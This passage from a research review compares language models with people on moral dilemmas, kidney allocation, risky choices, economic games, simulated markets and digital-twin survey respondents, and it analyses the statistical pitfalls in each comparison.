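Suppose a model answers "yes" in 20% of dilemmas when asked whether to act, and "no" in 60% of them when asked whether to refrain. Both answers favor acting, so its average support for action is 40%. A researcher who used only the first wording would report 20% and greatly overestimate the omission bias.

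A third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas from the online forum Reddit. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, the models still had both biases, while people had neither. The word "amplify" in the paper's title therefore fits only some of the results. A fourth study compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot.

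### Choosing who gets a kidney

Medical dilemmas can show how models combine several considerations. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, using questions earlier researchers had put to people. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all well behind current models.

In the first experiment, patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of people's answers went against the majority choice. For the models, the share ranged from 0.2% to 6.2%. But each model answered the questions 60 times, so this compares repeated answers from one model with answers from many people. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult a single system repeatedly, and that its answers should reflect the range of human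 opinion. That is a reasonable standard for a system that gives advice, but the figures don't show that a model is more decisive than an individual person.

The second experiment gives better evidence about weights. The researchers created eight patient profiles by combining two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (healthy or with skin cancer in remission). They compared every pair, using answers from 289 people and 30 runs of each model.

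All the models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. They often disagreed about the middle of the ranking, where a patient was better in one respect and worse in another. People generally prioritized age over drinking habits, while many models did the opposite. The two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the other attributes. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the lighter drinker.

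Less noise alone would not make someone always choose the younger patient. Suppose a person gives youth 3 points, light drinking 2 and good health 1.5. They would choose a healthy, light-drinking 70-year-old over a 30-year-old with neither advantage, by 3.5 points to 3. Without noise, they would make that choice every time. To always choose the younger patient, they would have to give youth more than 3.5 points. The DeepSeek models therefore seem to have given age a more extreme weight than people did. The models might still have made exceptions if the patients had been closer in age.

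A third experiment compared clear cases with controversial ones. When one patient was better on every attribute, more than 90% of people typically chose that patient, and the models did too. In controversial cases, most models often favoured the patient whom most people rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to expected years of life gained and to how much the patient would work after the transplant, and less weight to time spent waiting and to obesity.

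Some of this pattern would appear between any two judges with slightly different priorities. When one patient is better in every respect, nearly any way of weighing the criteria leads to the same choice. But when people are almost evenly divided, a small difference in weighting can reverse the majority, and a decisive model will then choose the less popular patient nearly every time. So the percentages can differ widely even if the underlying values are similar.

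### Coin flips and fine-tuning

Dickerson and colleagues also measured indecision directly, by adding an option to flip a coin. People used it in most kinds of case, while models rarely did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models but still much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". This changed some models' answers, but indecision remained rare.

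Offering a coin flip shows whether respondents will admit to being torn, which is different from whether they answer consistently when asked again. A person who chooses the coin flip might still pick the same patient every time if forced to decide, and a model that never chooses it might change its answer when the patients are listed in a different order.

To make models more like people, the researchers fine-tuned four open-source models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, then tested them on another 10 from each person. The best result came from Qwen-3-14B, whose accuracy rose from 58.0% to 76.7% on forced choices and from 45.2% to 65.8% when the coin was available.

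A decision tree, a simple statistical model fitted to the same decisions, scored 77.6% on forced choices and 64.4% with the coin, so the language model's wider knowledge gave it little or no advantage. Both models may have been close to the highest accuracy possible without information about who was deciding. If people split 75 to 25 over a pair of patients, a predictor without that information can't average more than 75% accuracy on that pair.

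The fine-tuned models also began to choose the coin flip, but more than 60% of those answers were in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had been indecisive. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models didn't learn when indecision is appropriate. But people's indecision was spread fairly evenly across the cases, so it may depend largely on who is answering. If so, a model given only the patients' details could match the overall rate of coin flips and still have most of them in the wrong cases.

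### Choosing between complete lives

The most informative comparison uses a much newer model and directly measures the noise in people's answers. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. These choices concern one's own good rather than whom to save, but they involve similar trade-offs between length of life and other things.

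Each story ran to several paragraphs and covered a person's work, family, friendships and death. The researchers started with 28 basic stories and randomly varied household income, age at death (60 to 90), year of birth, and whether the text mentioned hardship at work or good health. The main analysis covers 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, weighted to match the American population. GPT-5.4 answered the same questions before the researchers published any results, so it could not have memorised the results.

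Some people saw the same pair again about four weeks later, so their answers can be compared fairly with a model's repeated answers. The table converts the study's correlations into percentages.

| | People | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a randomly chosen person | 61% | 66% | 68% |
| Agrees with its own earlier answer | 74% | 92% | 94% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. It was also much more consistent than individual people, as well as more uniform than a group of people. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as much as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction. If the repeated questions kept the same order, this effect would have raised its consistency.

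Abdel Haq and colleagues then separated noise from disagreement. They assumed that a respondent answers at random with probability r and otherwise follows a fixed preference. Two answers from the same respondent both reflect that preference with probability (1 − r)², which is also the expected correlation between them. The correlation for people was 0.489, so their r was about 30%. For GPT-5.4, r was about 9% with direct answers and 6% with reasoning.

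With this noise removed, an average of 80% of people preferred the same life in a pair. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when answering directly and in 92% with reasoning, with standard errors of about 12 percentage points. A model can predict a person's answers better than another person can because it usually gives the majority's answer and rarely answers at random.

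The study also compares how much each attribute influenced the choices. In the table, people's response is 1 in every row. The last two rows show the response to an attribute divided by the response to income.

| | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|
| Response to income | 1.27 | 0.89 |
| Response to length of life | 1.84 | 2.02 |
| Response to hardship at work | 0.87 | 1.56 |
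| Length of life relative to income | 1.45 | 2.27 |
| Hardship relative to income | 0.69 | 1.75 |

Dividing by the response to income separates the weight given to each factor from noise in the answers. If a fifth of answers are random, every response shrinks by a fifth, but the ratio between any two stays the same. If GPT-5.4 had the same weights as people and differed only in noise, each of its responses would be about 1.3 times theirs. Its direct response to income is almost exactly that, but its response to length of life is higher, which suggests that it valued extra years somewhat more than people did.

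Without reasoning, the differences from people's valuations were small enough that chance could explain them. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 valued length of life relative to income at more than twice what people did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting choices but worse at estimating trade-offs. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that reasoning draws attention to the most striking features of a story, which often decide the choice, while trade-offs between income and years of life depend more on intuition.

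GPT-5.4 and people agreed most closely on the value of the basic stories, apart from the attributes the researchers had varied. The researchers estimated how much each of the 28 stories was worth in income. GPT-5.4's direct answers accounted for 84% of the variation in people's valuations, and the two sets of values rose together almost one for one. This is strong evidence that a model can recover average human preferences, including in a study it has never seen. The finding doesn't extend to every model, since GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini did less well.

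The researchers also tried to predict individuals' choices more accurately by giving GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, sex, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to subjects such as money, risk and long life. Neither version meaningfully improved the predictions. GPT-5.4 could usually predict which life most people would choose, but the added information did not help it identify the people who would choose the other.

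## Risky choices, games and markets

For gambles, games and markets, unlike moral dilemmas, economists can calculate what a perfectly rational and purely self-interested agent would do, and they have spent decades recording how people depart from it. Researchers have found that language models can share people's departures, follow the theory more closely than people do, or make errors that people don't. Some models show all three patterns.

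### Reasoning models and conversational models

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same three choices between gambles. They compared the answers with those of an imaginary agent that always chooses the gamble with the higher expected payoff (the average payoff weighted by probability).

| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
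|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.0 | 32.6 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The payoff maximiser chooses A, A and B. The researchers also turned every gain into a loss of the same size, and for those choices the payoff maximiser chooses B, B and A.

The models fell into two groups. Choices by the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of the payoff maximiser. For conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlations were below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. The leading model closest to people was Claude Haiku 4.5, a conversational model, whose choices had a correlation of 0.42 with theirs. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff maximiser's, probably because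 the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to choose differently from it.

The order of the options hardly affected the reasoning models but often changed the conversational models' choices. The same was true of switching from gains to losses. People were more like the reasoning models on both tests, which surprised Ge and colleagues in the case of losses. The scoring partly explains the result for losses. A respondent scores well by reversing its choice when gains become losses, as the payoff maximiser does. But choices also reverse in a classic human pattern, where someone takes a sure gain of 3,500 over a gamble and then gambles to avoid a sure loss of 3,500. The researchers also pooled people's answers, so if some people favoured the first option listed and others the last, these habits would cancel out.

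In another version, respondents saw a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each gamble instead of its odds. Earlier research had found that people choose differently when they learn odds from experience. With these lists, all the leading models became less like the payoff maximiser and more like people. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek R1 and large for the conversational models. People, by contrast, became more like the payoff maximiser. A researcher who used these models to study how investors react to a fund's track record, compared with its stated odds, could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong.

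Most models also made choices closer to the payoff maximiser's when they had to add a one-sentence explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of this improvement.

Ge and colleagues then fitted a version of prospect theory, the standard account of how people distort payoffs and probabilities. The fitted attitude to risk was 0.87 for both people and GPT-5.1, where 1 is neutral and lower values mean more caution. The decisiveness parameter for gains, which is higher when choices are less noisy, was 96 for people and 1,000, the highest value allowed, for GPT-5.1. This fit suggests that GPT-5.1 had the same attitude to risk as people and far less noise, but disagreement between people counts as noise here, as it did in the Moral Machine comparison. Another version of the theory fitted about as well and gave people a risk parameter of 0.04, which implies extreme caution.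 Three gambles are too few to tell which version is right, and the budget experiments also gave conflicting estimates of risk attitude.

### Beliefs and preferences

A poor choice between gambles can come from misjudging the odds or from an unusual attitude to the outcomes. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, a preliminary draft, Bini, Cong and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for each separately, with questions that psychologists had used to show human biases.

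Larger and newer models were more rational on questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro two. Larger and newer models were also more like people on questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of six questions, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the older Claude 2 to one.

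One of the preference questions comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Respondents first imagine receiving $1,000 and choose between a 50% chance of another $1,000 and a sure $500. They then imagine receiving $2,000 and choose between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a sure loss of $500. In both cases, they end up with $1,500 if they take the sure option and either $1,000 or $2,000 if they gamble. Most people take the sure option in the first case and the gamble in the second, so their choices depend on whether the options are described as gains or losses rather than on the money they end up with.

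This result seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' findings, since their reasoning models were more advanced than any that Bini and colleagues tested and also less like people. Bini and colleagues' models predate widespread training in reasoning, which may explain the difference. The larger models may also have been recalling famous answers, because Kahneman and Tversky's questions appear in many textbooks, whereas Ge and colleagues altered their gambles to make recall less likely. Neither study tested whether recall explains the difference. Bini and colleagues also used only six preference questions, and the gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku is a single answer.

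A one-sentence instruction to act as a rational investor who follows expected utility theory made the models more rational on both kinds of question and weakened any human-like preferences they had.

### Money now or later

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, had OpenAI's GPT models choose between earlier and later payments. GPT-3.5 chose by timing, and the amounts affected its choice only when both payments were due at the same time. They also estimated a yearly discount rate δ, which makes a payment due in a year worth 1/(1 + δ) of the same payment now. The 95% confidence interval was 1.715 to 1.948 for languages whose grammar marks the future weakly, and 1.948 to 2.210 for those that mark it strongly. At these rates, $100 in a year is worth $31 to $37 today. Goli and Singh describe the rates as notably larger than those found in earlier research.

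*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites this study for the general claim that models discount the future more than people do. A more recent experiment, in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), found the opposite. It used a standard set of 27 choices between money now and money later to estimate a daily discount rate, k. At that rate, a payment due in D days is worth 1/(1 + kD) of the same payment now. Consistency is the share of choices that fit the estimated k.

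| Respondent | k | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 93% |
| People in a control group | 0.013 | 96% |
| Qwen3-4B, told to answer as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 85% |
| Qwen3-8B, told to answer as a heroin user | 0.0025 | 89% |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | 94% |

By this measure, the two Qwen models were far more patient than people and slightly less consistent. The heroin persona raised their discount rates by a factor of 1.6, close to the factor of roughly 2 seen in real patients. Even with the persona, both models were more patient than the human control group.

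The choice of human benchmark matters as much as the choice of model. At this control group's k of 0.013, $100 in 180 days is worth about $30 today. At the rates Goli and Singh estimated, it is worth $56 to $61. The GPT models that looked impatient next to their human benchmark would have looked patient next to this control group. To settle whether models are more patient than people, researchers would have to ask both the same questions.

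### Games against other players

In a game, the best choice depends on what others do. Theorists usually compare behaviour with a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed 15 studies of how models play such games.

| Game | The decision | How models differed from people |
|---|---|---|
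| Dictator game | How much of a sum to give another player | GPT-3.5 was more generous |
| Prisoner's dilemma, played once | Whether to cooperate or betray | GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, people 37% |
| Guessing game | Which number will be closest to a fraction of the average | Several models were closer to equilibrium |
| Battle of the sexes | Which of two options to pick, when players want to match but have different favourites | GPT-4 and others coordinated worse |

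Teo describes the departures as strikingly consistent because models were fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people, but these departures don't all go in the same direction. In equilibrium, a selfish player keeps everything in a dictator game and betrays the other player in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. GPT-3.5 was more generous and cooperative than people, so it was further from equilibrium in these games, while models were closer to it than people in guessing games.

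This is a problem for Teo's theory that a person's decision is the textbook answer plus a correction for the limits of human calculation, while a model trained on the textbook gives the answer without the correction. The guessing games fit this theory, but in the prisoner's dilemma the textbook answer is to never cooperate, and GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people did.

The review is also weaker evidence than one might expect from 15 studies. Teo relied largely on abstracts, which rarely give the size of a difference. Two of the studies had no human data, and many of the others compared models with published results instead of recruiting people to play under the same conditions. Most of the named models are from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation.

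### Levels of reasoning

In the best-known guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. A player who gives no thought to the others might pick 50, the middle of the range. Someone who expects everyone to pick 50 should pick two-thirds of that, or 33.3. Someone who expects everyone to pick 33.3 should pick 22.2, and the next step gives 14.8. Economists call these players level 0, 1, 2 and 3. A player at level k picks

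50 × (2/3)^k

and the number approaches 0, the equilibrium, as k grows.

In the original experiment, people's guesses averaged about 37, so the winning number was about 24. Someone who worked out the equilibrium and picked 0 would have been further from the winning number than a level 2 player. Alekseenko and colleagues, whose 2025 study Teo cites, found that models guessed around 18 on average. With that average, the winning number is 12. A researcher who used these models to find the best strategy against people would therefore choose too low a number.

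Some people pick numbers near 50 or above, while many others pick between 22 and 33, so the human average is not a typical person's answer. In a second paper, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether a model could reproduce this mixture, using six sizes of Alibaba's older Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At each size, the guesses clustered around only one or two numbers. Raising the temperature widened a cluster but did not produce the other clusters found among people.

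Larger models mostly guessed lower, as if they reasoned through more steps, but the largest picked 44.4 at every temperature, which is further from equilibrium than the human average. Because 44.4 is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100, the model may have started from the highest number allowed instead of the middle. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed 39 when uncompressed but about 0.9 when heavily compressed to save memory. A guess that low would normally suggest very deep reasoning, but here it was a side effect of compression.

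Teo also ran a public goods game, in which four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to every player, so contributing one costs the giver 0.6 tokens but raises the group's total by 0.6. People typically start by giving about half and then cut back. Here, they cut back by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size.

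Teo concludes that a model retrieves one level of play for a given type of game and keeps to it. The strongest evidence comes from the 32-billion-parameter model. When asked how much it would give if the others gave a certain amount, it adjusted its answer about as much as people do. But in the actual game, it kept contributing at its usual level at nearly every temperature, even when told it was the last round.

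This may be partly because people often reduce their contributions when someone else in the group gives little, and a group of four copies of a cooperative model may have no such member. The finding also doesn't hold for all models. Teo cites Affonso's 2026 benchmark of 25 models, in which capable models stopped cooperating in the last round of a game with a known end.

*Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao and colleagues, 2024) studied levels of reasoning with the 11–20 money request game. Each of two players asks for an amount from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other also gets a bonus of 20. Asking for 20 requires no thought about the opponent, 19 is the best reply to 20, 18 to 19, and so on, so each request indicates a level of reasoning.

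The models' requests did not match people's, and they changed when the prompt asked for a rational answer instead of a human-like one, or when the researchers translated the instructions into another language. Even Centaur, a model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, failed to reproduce the human pattern. Some larger models seemed to misunderstand the rules, and models' explanations did not always match their choices. In such cases, the number a model requests is not a reliable sign of how many steps of reasoning it used.

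### How much the players differ

Models can reproduce the average results of a game and still miss most of the variation. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated followers with 120 people under six conditions in a public goods game where a leader contributed first, either by choice or because the rules required it. The average contributions had a correlation of 0.915, but the models' responses reportedly varied 20 to 300 times less than people's. If this refers to variance, the standard deviations differ by a factor of about 4 to 17.

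The followers also differed in what they responded to, which the correlation doesn't show. How much the leader gave had a larger effect than whether the leader had a choice, twice as large for people and nearly eight times as large for the models. Because the amount mattered more to both, the correlation across six averages would be high even with this difference.

The gap in spread was smaller in a foraging task. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, had 100 copies of Llama 3.3 70B choose among nine locations, where those with more food also had a higher risk of attack by a predator, and compared them with 764 people who had done the same task. The model's fitted preference for risk averaged 0.65, close to the people's 0.74, but its standard deviation was a little over half theirs (0.19 compared with 0.33).

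The researchers then used personas to make agents cautious, neutral or bold. On a scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of the agents' average location rose from 0.70 without personas to 1.89 with them, which was more than the 1.36 for people. The researchers had chosen to make half of these 800 agents bold. As with Horton's mixtures of personas, researchers need human data to set the right amount of spread.

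Okada and colleagues also had agents forage in pairs, with each pair's location halfway between its members' choices. Partners moved towards each other, as people do, but the bolder partner compromised more in human pairs, while the more cautious partner did in agent pairs. People also responded to their partner's latest move, but the agents showed no detectable sign of doing so. Comparing only the final compromises would not have revealed either difference.

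### Markets

When players trade or make forecasts together, small differences between them can build up over time. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, recreated an experiment in which six participants forecast a price for 50 rounds, and their average forecast p̄ determines what the price turns out to be. Apart from a small random amount, the price follows one of two rules:

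Positive feedback: p = (20/21)(p̄ + 3)

Negative feedback: p = (20/21)(123 − p̄)

Under both rules, a forecast of 60 produces a price of 60. If everyone forecasts 70 instead, positive feedback produces a price of 69.5, so the forecast almost comes true and forecasters have little reason to correct it. This resembles a stock market, where optimism raises demand. Negative feedback produces a price of 50.5, so everyone can see that they were badly wrong. This resembles farming, where growers who expect high prices produce a large crop, which lowers prices.

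In human groups, prices settle near 60 under negative feedback but can stay away from it for a long time under positive feedback. Groups of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 agents showed the same contrast, with prices approaching 60 quickly under negative feedback and more slowly under positive feedback. However, the agents' forecasting strategies differed less from one another than people's did.

The resemblance also depended on the settings. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried nine combinations of temperature and memory, and recommend a high temperature and a memory of at least three rounds. They could identify the better settings because they had human results for comparison. A researcher simulating a new kind of market would have no such results, and so would not know which settings to trust.

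In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models produce bubbles, in which prices rise far above an asset's value and then crash. Traders bought and sold an asset that paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal probability, while cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters bought the asset back for 14. The asset was worth 14 throughout, because its average dividend of 0.7 equaled the interest on 14 in cash.

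The researchers ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models. Each model market had 20 copies of the same model. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the researchers' reported mean squared error.

| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble and crash |
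| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Price below 14, then a recovery |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 |

People's prices were typically off by more than the asset's value. No model produced a bubble nearly that large, although Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced smaller bubbles that ended in a crash. Gemini's pattern was neither rational nor humanlike, since a trader who understands the task should always be willing to buy below 14, and no human market fell so far below that price. All six models are now old, and Henning and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might well stay closer to 14 if they behave as they did with gambles.

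The bubbles may have been missing partly because the traders were identical. Someone who pays 30 for an asset worth 14 usually hopes to sell it to someone else for more, and such a sale is less likely when every trader values the asset the same way. Henning and colleagues therefore also ran three markets that mixed all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a bubble with a lower peak than the human average, so mixing models did not reliably restore the human pattern.

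The two market studies reach different conclusions about simulation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tested whether models would respond to a change in the market's rules in the same direction as people. The models did, and the researchers consider them promising. Henning and colleagues advise against using models even for pilot studies, because their work required models to make the human mistake behind bubbles on a large scale, and the models mostly didn't. An economist who used GPT-4o traders to test a rule for preventing bubbles might conclude that the rule worked, when no bubble would have formed without it.

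## Simulated survey respondents and digital twins

Survey researchers want to know what the average person thinks, but also who holds which opinion and how opinions on one subject relate to opinions on another. Silicon samples are meant to provide this information, and digital twins are meant to provide it for particular people.

### From persona text to recorded answer

To build a silicon sample, a researcher starts with a list of real or invented people and their traits. A program turns each entry into a persona prompt, adds a survey question with its answer options, and sends the text to the model. The program then records the option the model chose as a number, and repeats the process for each question. The result looks like an ordinary survey dataset, with one row per simulated person.

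A digital twin works the same way, except that the prompt contains much more information about one real person. Many twins are built from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and shopping choices. The prompt for each twin contains all of that person's answers, about 128,000 characters of text. Usually the twin exists only in the prompt, and the model itself is unchanged. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that many companies would want twins built from the mixed customer and panel data they already hold, but that published work lacks such twins.

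Each twin represents a real person, so researchers can compare its answers with that person's one by one. Many tests of silicon samples compare only the totals. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) notes that matching totals doesn't establish that individual answers or differences between subgroups are right.

Researchers can ask a model to simulate 30 people's answers at once, or to state the likely distribution of answers, instead of collecting one reply at a time. In work by Nicole Meister and colleagues, described in *Social Science Moves In Silico* (Miller, 2025), both methods gave more human-like variation than the probabilities the model assigned to the options before answering.

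### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of digital twins so far, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the Twin-2K-500 sample to take part in 19 new studies, and 1,784 did, many in several. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone was to share a news article or apply for a job. The twins, which ran on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

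The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the distance between the person's answer and the twin's, expressed as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the distance is one-sixth of the range and the accuracy is 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' for each outcome.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
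|---|---|---|
| All of the person's earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy looks high in every row because even a random answer is rarely at the opposite end of the scale. The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 0.014 over a prompt with no personal information, and it was not significantly better than 14 demographic facts. It did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Even a perfect twin could not reach a correlation of 1, because people don't always repeat their own answers.

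Peng and colleagues give an example of how correlation can improve when accuracy does not. Suppose two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might both answer 3, while twins built from full data might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is off by one, but the second pair shows which person feels less in control. Such twins could help a researcher rank people but not estimate how they feel.

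The twins' averages were also unreliable, differing from people's by 0.352 standard deviations on average, roughly the error expected from surveying only ten people. The researchers also tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the twins' data. The highest correlation with any setup was 0.232.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins differed from people. The first is that the twins were too much alike, with answers that varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were 0.252 of the scale away from its human's answers, but only 0.175 away from those the same model gave with no personal information.

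Twins also relied on stereotypes. A twin built from all 500 answers was even closer to a twin built from demographics alone, at a distance of 0.132. Two people of the same age, sex, education and party might therefore get similar twins even if most of their other answers differed. These comparisons probably make the twins look somewhat worse than they are. Answers to two prompts from the same model reflect all of the same tendencies, while a person's answers contain noise that no twin could predict.

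The third distortion is representation bias, meaning that the twins were more accurate for some groups than for others. They did better for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views or moderate religious attendance.

The twins also had ideological biases, though these did not fit neatly on a left-right scale. They were more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of algorithms that screen job applicants. But they gave lower creativity ratings to ideas labelled as coming from humans.

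Finally, the twins were too rational and knew too much. They tended to answer factual questions perfectly, even when the people they modelled did not. They also failed to show the compromise effect, in which people favour an option more when it lies between two others. People also tend to keep whichever option is already selected. The twins showed this default effect strongly in a classic experiment, probably because the published result was in the training text, but did not show it in a new one. Testing twins on famous experiments can therefore make them seem more human than they are.

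### Interviews and the 85% figure

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, a better-known study, gives a much more favourable impression. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 Americans for two hours about their life and opinions. They then gave GPT-4o the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate that person. The model and the person both answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. The people answered the same questions again two weeks later.

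The model's answers matched people's first answers 68.85% of the time, while people's own second answers matched their first 81.25%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85% that many later papers quote.

This figure is compatible with a correlation of 0.20 because the two numbers measure different things. A model can raise its match rate by predicting common answers, even if it can't distinguish one person from another. Agents built from demographics alone scored 71% on the same measure, so the interviews closed only about half of the gap between demographic prompts and people's own consistency.

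The two studies' correlations are not comparable either, because Park and colleagues calculated theirs across the questions each person answered, while Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question. Suppose Ann answers three questions with 7, 5 and 1, Ben answers them with 6, 3 and 2, and both of their twins answer 6, 4 and 1. Across questions, the twins' answers correlate at 0.997 with Ann's and 0.92 with Ben's, because they reflect which statements people tend to endorse. But the twins' answers are identical, so they contain no information about how Ann differs from Ben.

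Zhang and Ma (2026) found this pattern in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, where they calculated both kinds of correlation for the same twins. The correlations across questions were medium to large, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half the tasks they were within the range expected from random answers.

The questions differed too. The General Social Survey asks about subjects that often come up in a life story, such as work, family and religion. A later check found that the interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for another four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations and products. Earlier twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data had predicted people's answers to questions held out from the original survey 88% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers, so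 that method also looked good on more familiar questions.

### The same interviews with a newer model

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Park and colleagues reran the simulation with Claude Opus 5.5 and measured the distortions others had reported. They also removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, which partly addresses a concern Peng and colleagues had raised. Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth owns shares in it.

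| Measure | Demographic prompts | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Median size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Agreement with the real person | 61% | 73% | 80% |
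| Agreement with a simulation given no personal information | 75% | 64% | not applicable |

The last two rows, which cover 200 of the participants, are the best evidence that a twin can represent an individual. Simulations prompted with demographics were closer to the generic model than to the person, as in the mega-study, but those given interviews and survey answers were closer to the person. Interviews alone did no better on the General Social Survey than survey answers alone, although the first version of the paper had found interviews better.

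The correlations between questions were still too high. The simulated people were more consistent than real people, in that one of their opinions better predicted the others. A researcher studying how people form political views could mistake this consistency for evidence that voters think in coherent ideologies, when many real voters hold a mixture of views.

The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to one divided by the square of the effect size. If a simulation makes an effect look 4.9 times larger than it is, a researcher who uses it to choose a sample size will recruit about one twenty-fourth of the people needed. The simulated and human effects were strongly correlated (0.92), but that correlation is based on only five experiments.

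Richer data didn't help models predict people's choices in economic games, such as sharing money with a stranger. No prompt did better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. Newer models were not better in every respect either, since GPT-4o's answers with demographic prompts had varied nearly as much as people's.

### Whether the answers keep the structure of a scale

Psychologists measure a trait such as extraversion by asking several questions and combining the answers. The combined score is only meaningful if the questions measure the same trait. Before comparing two groups' scores, psychologists check whether the questions form the same clusters in both groups (configural invariance) and whether each question is as strongly related to its trait in one group as in the other (metric invariance). Without metric invariance, a difference of five points may not mean the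 same thing in both groups.

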